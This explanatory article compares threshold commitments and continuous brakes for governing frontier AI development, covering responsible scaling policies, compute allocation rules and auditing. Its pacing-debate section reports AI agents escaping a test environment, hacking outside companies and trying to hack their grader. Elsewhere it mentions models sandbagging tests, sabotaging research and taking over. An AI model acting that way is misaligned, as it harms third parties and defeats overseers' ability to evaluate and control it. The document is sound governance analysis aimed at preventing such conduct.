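# Fire-alarm and brake models of commitments on dangerous AI capabilities

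## What are the fire-alarm and brake models?

The fire-alarm and brake models are two ways for AI developers and governments to commit to restraint on dangerous AI. Under the fire-alarm model, or threshold commitment, development runs freely until a test detects a dangerous capability, and then those who made the commitment must carry out a prearranged response. Under the brake model, or continuous brake, development is always limited in pace or scale, whether or not anyone has detected a danger.

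Both concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build them, using enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute". Developers use it for training (the long calculation that produces a model's weights), research experiments, and inference (running finished models for customers or their own staff). The weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Because compute is an input, an inspector can in principle measure how much of it a company uses, and for what, without testing any model.

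It is harder to know what a new model can do. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a dangerous task, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Evaluators can't have a novice actually make one, so they rely on substitutes like question sets or laboratory work with harmless organisms. If the results are worrying, the developer can add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask for, or guarding the weights more closely. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' safety policies and finds that the dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

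Automated AI research prompted much of the 2026 debate. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Anthropic uses the phrase for the advanced stage of this process, when, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* puts it, AI systems "can design and build their own successors with little human input". If better models speed up the development of still better ones, a company has less time between noticing a danger and having to deal with it.

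### Why commit in advance

It is much easier for a developer to commit to holding back a dangerous model before that model exists. Once the model is finished, the developer has already paid for the training, customers are waiting, rivals may be weeks behind, and everyone involved has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, so that the option exists if someone wants it, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

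Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of threshold commitments, gives two more reasons in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The first is that safeguards take a long time to build, so an early promise gives security teams a target to plan towards. The second is that people can sign the same promise even if they disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can sign because they expect the promise to protect against it, and those who doubt it will ever arrive can sign because they expect to do little beyond some testing.

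The drawback of an early promise is that it is based on less knowledge. Karnofsky concedes that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates the problem with an imagined promise from 2020 to pause if AI ever showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since met that condition and others like it, so companies should now pause. A sceptic could reply that people in 2020 would have drawn the line in the wrong place. Either way, people's ideas of what counts as alarming seem to change once the systems arrive, and a written promise at least makes that change visible.

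### Two rules and four questions

Let c be the capability of a developer's best model on some scale. Let T be the capability threshold, and H the higher level at which serious harm becomes possible. The two models are then:

- Threshold commitment: when c ≥ T, a set restraint applies until the required safeguards are in place. When c < T, there is no restraint.
- Continuous brake: at all times, the growth of c stays at or below a limit s. The limit can instead apply to the growth of an input, such as the compute that goes into AI research.

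The distance H − T is the safety margin. A brake limits the growth rate of c, which guarantees that crossing the margin takes at least (H − T)/s, though it never prevents a developer from reaching H. A threshold commitment governs the level of c and guarantees no minimum time, so if growth is fast enough, c can jump from below T to above H between one test and the next.

Treating c as a single number is a simplification. Company policies set separate thresholds for different dangers, and a developer can only estimate c from its evaluations. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests measuring overall pace with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Limits on inputs avoid having to measure capability, but inputs track capability only loosely.

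Four questions bring out what any particular proposal amounts to: what starts the restraint, what it restrains, who decides, and what ends it.

A test result triggers the response under a threshold commitment, while a brake applies from the day the rule comes into force and requires no finding about any model.

A commitment can restrict training, internal use (the company running a model for its own purposes, including AI research) or public release. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, and the two groups of companies were not identical. A limit on release alone would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company could keep using unreleased models to build their successors. The AI Futures Project therefore aims most of its proposals at what happens inside the company.

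"Who decides" covers who writes the rule, who judges whether it applies, and who can change it. Under a voluntary policy the developer does all three, and all twelve policies provide for their own revision. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they still define their own thresholds. For its brakes, the AI Futures Project assumes that the US government sets the limit and that outside auditors working inside the companies check compliance.

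Under a threshold commitment, work resumes once the safeguards are ready. A brake has no built-in end, so somebody has to loosen it, either on a fixed date or at a regulator's discretion. A proposal that leaves this open is missing a large part of the policy.

### One developer over two years

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's best model scores 100 on a capability scale, with T at 130 and H at 150. Its models help build their successors, so the gains get larger each quarter. The developer could have either a threshold commitment, under which it stops all training at T for the six months it needs to build safeguards, or a continuous brake of 5 points a quarter.

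| End of quarter | No restraint | Threshold commitment | Continuous brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 3 | 115 | 115 | 114 |
| 4 | 122 | 122 | 119 |
| 5 | 131 | 131 (alarm) | 124 |
| 6 | 142 | 131 (halted) | 129 |
| 7 | 155 | 131 (halted) | 134 |
| 8 | 170 | 142 | 139 |

After two years the restrained versions are only three points apart. The developer with the threshold commitment continues at full speed for fifteen months, pauses for six, and resumes with its safeguards in place. The developer with the brake starts slowing down in the third quarter, long before there is anything dangerous to detect. It passes 130 in the seventh quarter with no duty to add safeguards, and at the same speed it will pass 150 in the eleventh. In return, it has more time between those two points, because it takes a year to get from 130 to 150,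 while an unrestrained developer takes about five months.

The comparison depends on the assumptions. If the evaluations read 15 points too low, the model that truly scores 142 appears to score 127, and the alarm first sounds at the end of the seventh quarter, when the true score is 155 and already past the point of serious harm. The brake is unaffected because it depends only on the change between two readings, so a constant error cancels out, though an error that grows over time would not. If instead the tests are accurate but the safeguards take two years to build, the threshold commitment holds the developer at 131 for those two years, while the brake lets it continue past 150 without the safeguards.

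### Where the familiar proposals fit

The standard form of the fire alarm is the if-then commitment, under which work stops if a model has capability X and safeguards Y are not in place. Most company safety frameworks contain such a commitment, and the number of these frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A conditional pause is a fire alarm that triggers a halt. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposed one for the leading developers and cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The paper distinguished its proposal from calls at the time for a temporary moratorium, which were not tied to evaluations.

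A speed limit on AI progress is a brake. So is a rule that sets a minimum share of compute for serving outside customers, because it limits the compute left for research. An unconditional pause is a brake with s set to zero. The AI Futures Project says that raising the minimum share for outside customers to 100% would essentially be a pause, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), describes those who want a pause as wanting to set the pace of development to zero.

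A fixed cap on training compute fits these models less neatly. It applies at all times, so it is a continuous brake in the broad sense, but it limits scale rather than speed. A developer can reach the cap as fast as it likes and then keep improving its models with better algorithms. The call to prohibit superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported on it in 2025, is similar. It would limit capability without waiting for a test to find danger, and would not by itself slow progress below that limit.

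### Other names, and other fire alarms

"Fire alarm" and "brake" are informal labels. People in the debate mostly talk about "if-then commitments", "conditional pauses" and, since the summer of 2026, "pacing". After OpenAI's agents hacked two outside firms, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of having to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for "coordinated initiatives" to pace frontier AI development.

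Pacing is a broader idea than a continuous brake. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction, which a threshold commitment could also do. OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement on the view that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). This describes a brake that stays off until something like an alarm triggers it. The meaning of "brakes" also varies. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, uses "step on the brakes" to mean a pause and contrasts it with pacing, which he compares to not bolting a rocket engine to the car.

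"Fire alarm" has two older meanings that are easy to confuse with a threshold commitment. The first comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), where a fire alarm is a public signal that makes it socially acceptable to show concern. Yudkowsky draws on a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. He argues that an alarm works because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. A threshold commitment does not need such public agreement, because it can oblige a company to act on a test result that nobody outside the company has seen.

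The second meaning comes from political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and then responds to the complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of the first, and the 2014 investigations into reports of veterans dying on waiting lists for care as an example of the second. The attraction of fire alarms is that somebody else does the monitoring. The weakness, discussed in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021), is that whoever raises the alarm has their own interests,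 and may stay silent or complain too often. Threshold commitments on AI mostly rely on scheduled tests rather than complaints, so in these terms they are closer to a police patrol.

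## How does a threshold commitment work?

The written form of the threshold commitment dates from September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, published METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A responsible scaling policy, in its definition, states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on. METR wanted every such policy to cover five elements:

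- Limits: which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or might be.
- Protections: which current measures the developer needs in order to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections can't improve quickly.
- Accountability: how outsiders can verify and criticize what the developer does, and how it avoids rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

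Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind the same month. METR's list is a template that does not specify the capability, test or safeguards. Karnofsky, who collaborated with METR on the idea, gave a complete example in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, about a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He invented the commitment for illustration, but it overlaps heavily with what companies had already published.

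### From a threat to a tripwire

Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If a model could do the same, everyone with access to it could get expert coaching. Karnofsky presents this as a hypothesis because, for example, strict controls on key materials and technologies might stop a novice however good the advice was.

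The next step is to choose the capability that would make the threat real, which Karnofsky calls the tripwire. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10%, and imagines the person having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. These numbers are only suggestions, but without some like them, two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the tripwire.

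Company thresholds are usually vaguer. In the policies that METR compared in 2025, Anthropic's threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's covered models that gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison were with current tools instead, the threshold would rise every time a competitor released a better model.

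In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for tripwire capabilities that could plausibly arrive soon, that connect to a credible threat, and that can be described precisely enough to design a test. The potential damage must also be very high, so he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Large-scale fraud might fail this criterion, because banks would probably improve their detection after the first incidents, before the losses got that large.

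His remaining criterion is that the safeguards must be difficult to put in place. If a cheap, quick measure would remove the risk, the developer should adopt it now rather than wait for an alarm. He ends up with six candidates: advising novices on weapons, strengthening a state's weapons program, making persuasion far cheaper, strengthening a state's cyber operations, speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and automating AI research.

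### A test that gives early warning

Harmless laboratory work resembles the real task more closely than the other substitutes for the experiment that nobody can run, but it is slow and expensive. Karnofsky suggests another substitute, in which a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises participants over chat. This would reveal nothing about any existing model, but it would show which steps advice helps with most, and the transcripts could supply questions for an automated test. Question sets are the cheapest and most common substitute.

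An easy test like that works by elimination. Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons adviser, it might require the model to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of equal difficulty. The reasoning is then:

model has the tripwire capability ⇒ it can pass the limit eval ⇒ it can pass the easy test

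A model that fails the easy test lacks the capability, but a pass is inconclusive, so the developer needs to run a harder test. If the model passes even the limit eval, no practical test remains that could reassure the developer, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as though the model may well have crossed the tripwire.

Testing only works if the testers get the best performance the model is capable of. A capable model can fail because of clumsy prompting or because its safety training makes it refuse the questions. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison address this problem, for instance by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses. Easy tests also become less informative once models can pass them. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The results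 no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but they were not enough to show that it was high.

The response has to begin before the dangerous capability arrives, because tests happen at intervals and safeguards take time to put in place. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level. The threshold is supposed to trigger an alert if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In the notation used earlier, the alert threshold is T and the critical level is near H. An alert does not automatically lead to new safeguards. If Google DeepMind concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

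A developer that tests less often needs a wider safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months and a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) records in its published policy history that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024. It also admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict that far ahead with confidence. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Other developers tie testing to events. OpenAI's policy covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and AI agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier.

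### The safeguards, and what stops without them

Karnofsky's commitment imposes two requirements once a model reaches the tripwire. The developer may deploy the model only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Neither requirement is much use alone, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. For the same reason, a developer under this commitment could not publish the weights of such a model.

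Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. For deployment, Karnofsky suggests a red team, which tries to extract the forbidden advice and approves the safeguards only if the team fails. For storage, he points to guidelines from the research organization RAND on the security needed against different kinds of attacker.

If the developer can't meet these requirements, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. A company that waited until the model was finished would have to delete it just after spending a great deal of money on it. Karnofsky says that in practice the commitment probably means pausing development as soon as there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

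Which activity a developer stops can depend on which safeguard is missing. METR proposed, for example, that a developer unable to prevent misuse of a model with dangerous capabilities should not deploy it, even internally. A developer unable to protect the model's weights should secure them as well as it can and build no further models with such capabilities until its security improves. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, adopted almost the same division. Its policy is to restrict deployment if deployment safeguards are inadequate and to pause development if security is inadequate.

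For some capabilities, nobody knows what adequate safeguards would be. METR's examples are a model that could bring about human extinction, or one that could automate AI research and quickly lead to such a situation. METR suggested that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause in those cases, until the science of AI safety had advanced far enough. A fire alarm with that response is close to a call for an unconditional pause that starts later.

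METR and Karnofsky both included an exception that would let a developer continue scaling if less careful competitors were pressing ahead. METR wanted the developer to exhaust other options first, such as pushing hard for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

### Who checks

Karnofsky thought voluntary promises were useful mainly as prototypes. He did not expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he believed the scheme would eventually need qualified outside auditors and the force of law. In 2024 he sketched a timeline in which more institutions would publish commitments over the next year or two, followed by formal standards and outside audits, and then by regulation based on whatever had proved practical.

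All twelve policies in METR's comparison include some provision for accountability, but the company usually makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the chief executive, who has the most to lose from a delay. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can overrule the group and accept whatever risk remains.

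### What developers made of the design

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic, and sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to write one. In METR's December 2025 tallies, nine of twelve policies had capability thresholds, but only seven of those nine had the complete design, which also includes conditions for halting development. The seven were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon had thresholds but promised only to withhold deployment. xAI's deployment rule required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That measures how well the model refuses, so a very dangerous model with good refusal training could pass.

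The current frameworks of the three leading developers have drifted apart:

| Developer | Thresholds | What follows from them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | "High" and "Critical" capability | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | "Tracked" and "Critical" capability levels | For misuse: safeguards before external release, and adequate security for the weights |
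| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Capability levels mapped to safeguards | The map is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do whatever others do |

All three still match capabilities to safeguards, but they differ on what happens when the safeguards are missing. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release, and it may continue development without them as long as it judges its security adequate. It also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that releasing its own model adds little risk if equally capable ones are available with few safeguards. There is some sense in this, but it means one careless competitor can lower the standard for everybody.

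OpenAI's version may not last much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the EU law must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so there is always a further threshold to serve as an alarm. The voluntary policies could use the same requirement. Signatories also agree to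 proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

### The case for waiting for evidence

When METR published its proposal, the main alternative on offer was an immediate pause. Many who argued for the conditional kind were just as worried about AI. In Karnofsky's *We’re Not Ready* (2023), he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, above 10% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current path. If it were up to him, the world would pause at once. (He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, and so had a financial interest in the company.)

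But it was not up to him, and many people disagreed. Some expected safety research to keep up, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He thought they could all still sign a conditional promise. Agreeing on one set of conditions would not rule out adding others later. He thought the most valuable step was to establish that the world should prepare for a pause at all.

The conditional version also requires less up front, since nobody has to stop anything they are already doing. Supporters thought a later pause would help safety research too, because researchers would have more capable models to study, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade people to keep the pause going longer. These advantages depend on the alarm going off in time.

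A third argument was that the threat of a halt would make developers build safeguards early. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written after he had joined Anthropic, offers some evidence. He credits the company's policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required many teams to cooperate, most of which had other priorities, and he believes they would not have managed it without something like the policy. The next level of safeguards included protection against state-backed attackers, which he thought the company could not achieve in time without slowing down drastically, and the urgency disappeared. This is one insider's account, and nobody can observe the same company without the policy. Still, it is plausible that a deadline motivates people only when they think they can meet it.

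A pause is easier to accept if everyone knows what would end it. Most people who call for a pause have some idea of what would allow work to resume, and supporters of threshold commitments urged them to write it down so that a company or legislature could see what it was agreeing to. Supporters also hoped that voluntary policies would make laws easier to pass, because a government can more easily require the last few companies to do what most of the industry already does than devise new rules itself.

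### The objection: halt until safety is shown

Critics at the time replied that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. They wanted development to halt by default and continue only after developers had shown someone outside the company that the next system would be safe.

A simple threshold commitment and a default halt both stop development when the evidence of danger is clear and let it continue when the evidence of safety is clear. They differ when tests are inconclusive, because only the threshold commitment then lets work continue. Inconclusive results were likely to be common in 2023 because the science of evaluation was still young.

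The critics also disliked pausing "until" the safeguards are ready, because that assumes adequate safeguards are possible. A company that decides for itself when to resume faces the same competitive pressure that made it rush. Some critics even objected to the word "responsible", fearing that governments would take it as a reason to leave the problem to the companies.

Supporters answered that a good policy puts the burden on the developer, which must show before each major step that its model is safely below the threshold. They also said they were not offering a substitute for law. METR revised its page in October 2023 because readers worried that it would give the opposite impression, or would seem to favor conditional pauses over an immediate, reliable global pause. Karnofsky expected regulation to be stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves, and feared that a badly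 designed immediate pause could backfire. He thought it wrong to oppose an improvement just because people might mistake it for a full solution.

Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. According to Karnofsky, the company activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The burden of proof was therefore on showing safety, as supporters had said it would be. But the uncertainty led to more safeguards rather than a halt. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, including a randomized controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

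Threshold commitments may never have been meant mainly to halt AI development. In 2023 METR wrote that, with accurate enough evaluations, they should be expected to halt it wherever dangerous capabilities appeared. But looking back in 2026, Karnofsky, one of their chief designers, lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". Anyone who backed the policies in 2023 mainly to get a pause was relying on a result he had not counted on. He had hoped they would make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators something tested to build on, and help people agree about the risks.

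## How does a continuous brake work?

AI research uses chips, electricity, human researchers' time and, increasingly, the work of AI systems. Most continuous brakes ration one of these inputs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) points out that a rule can only slow development by reducing an input or by making developers use their inputs less efficiently, for example by banning designs in which a model reasons in a form people can't read. The proposals differ in which input they ration and in how an outsider could check compliance. They are presented as drafts, and nearly all date from the second half of 2026.

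### Where the pacing debate came from

In June 2026, two senior Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They thought AI systems were getting close to improving themselves without human oversight. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios.

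The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* went online a week later. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

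This request covers only AI that builds AI, and it leaves open how fast development should go, which mechanism should slow it, and who would decide to use the tools. That may be why so many senior people could sign, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

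Signatories distinguish pacing from pausing mainly by how much progress continues. Dean Ball, a signatory whom Mowshowitz quotes, has in mind temporarily slowing AI progress below the rate it would otherwise reach, but keeping it much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic is far more worried, and puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. He wants the extra time for work such as developing better methods of seeing what goes on inside a model, outside audits, and automating research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). Although both men signed the letter, they would probably choose different speeds.

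The policy writer Anton Leicht considers a pause a blunder because progress might later resume in a worse position. He describes pacing as choosing a speed and changing it as security and institutions improve or fall behind, but complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that no one knows what that means in practice.

### Amodei's case for slowing down first

The fullest argument by a developer for restraint before any alarm is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. If that continued unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

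Amodei's second reason is the OpenAI incident. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small because the agents' abilities were limited. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same inclinations and greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asks every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

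He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show the behavior researchers need to study. He believes that if pacing added "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

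The second reason is hard to reconcile with the idea of a brake that needs no alarm, because the incident was plainly a kind of alarm. But it did not match any threshold that someone had written down for slowing the whole industry, and Amodei's argument is about how little time fast progress leaves to respond. He says pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training, he says.

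He proposes first placing evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, then attempting a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The essay's opening argument does not set a speed, but "an extra year or two" is a rough measure for judging the mechanisms that do.

### Compute allocation rules

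A compute allocation rule limits the share of a company's computing power that can go into making better models. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed such a rule for frontier companies. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers. It would also have to use at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, or donate that compute to safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for all capability work, including training new models, running experiments, and running the AI systems that help with both.

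Safety research also contributes to capabilities. A better method of getting models to follow instructions, for example, also makes them more useful. The group therefore assumes that the safety allocation would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute spent on them directly, which amounts to treating a fifth of the safety research as capability research. In the group's model, the company has an effective 10% for capability work, as it would under a single rule that reserved 90% for customers.

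That would be a drastic change if today's companies resemble Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, which uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Going from 64% to 5% would cut capability compute by more than 90%. The company could keep its chips running, though, and use most of the freed compute to serve paying customers.

Each minimum has an obvious loophole. A company could have a friendly customer use its models to produce training data and then buy the data back, making research compute look like customer compute. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

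A company could also label capability research as safety research. The authors doubt that a regulator could tell the two apart, since most research is a mixture of both and the company knows far more about it. They would instead require the company to publish its results. A company that did capability research on this compute would then pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. But if it had to publish everything, it would keep its best code and algorithms out of its safety experiments, which would make them less relevant to its real models. The authors therefore suggest allowing approved exceptions for things like code that reveals a model's architecture, and starting with a share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. The share could rise towards 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability progress.

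In the team's projections, the two minimums take effect when AI has fully automated software engineering, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Team members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. Most of the added time comes at relatively low capability levels. The team considers this a defect because it expects later stages to be more dangerous and their AI systems to be more useful for safety research.

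Waiting for that milestone would also bring back a problem of fire alarms. The government might change its mind in the meantime, or people might not all agree that the milestone had arrived until companies had passed more dangerous ones. The group therefore recommends starting a trial at once, with a safety minimum of 5 to 20%.

By November, Larsen and Dean had switched to a simpler rule, a direct cap on the share of compute used for capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway AI-driven research, by about a year. They call the estimate rough, and think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used the time to set up something more durable. Still, their estimate is the only one of the late-2026 estimates discussed here that reaches the lower end of what Amodei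 hoped for.

A rule can also increase safety research without slowing capability progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking the extra safety compute from serving customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, with more safety research done by then. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety research more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models. Which source leaves customers better off depends on how much they gain once the developers reach the end of this period of rapid progress.

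In Gan's main simulation, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research does at most one percentage point better. This suggests that much of the benefit people expect from a brake might come from the extra safety research rather than the delay. However, the model limits in advance how long any capability may be delayed, so it can't show what a long delay would achieve. It also assumes a relationship between safety compute and safety that nobody has measured.

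### Checking where the compute went

To check any of this, an auditor needs to know what a company's chips were doing. The full version of the November proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), sets out a procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the number of hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and data.
2. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. A job that advances capabilities at all counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety.
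3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with descriptions of around thirty randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen think this basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error is larger than the August proposal's entire 5% capability allowance, and an auditor could not distinguish a company that stayed within the allowance from one that used twice as much. An error of that size would matter less under a 15% cap.

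In August the group had suggested that interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it preferred auditors working inside the companies. It also wanted the government to measure what the models can do, including models used only internally, so that the government could adjust the limits if progress was still too fast. A company might respond by making its models underperform on the tests. The group expects auditors to catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

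Such accounts matter even for brakes that do not mention compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### Keeping the newest models out of research

The AI Futures Project's alternative to its compute minimums would interrupt recursive self-improvement by barring models from doing or assisting with AI research until at least nine months after they finish training. A company could train and sell a better model, but its own researchers would have to keep using an older one. Another version would bar every model above a fixed level of capability from AI research.

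The group projects that, compared with the compute minimums, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress at lower capability levels and force slower progress at higher ones, which is closer to the pattern it wants. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve the model's own goals. The public would probably get to use each model before that model contributed to the next one, which is roughly the reverse of the usual order.

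The rule's effect depends on how fast AI is improving. A nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one when progress is slow, but far behind when progress is fast. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will amount to much should therefore expect the rule to have little effect, and the authors hope some of them will accept it for that reason.

Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Some cases would be hard, since the same coding assistant might fix both a billing page and a program that trains AI models. The authors would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily.

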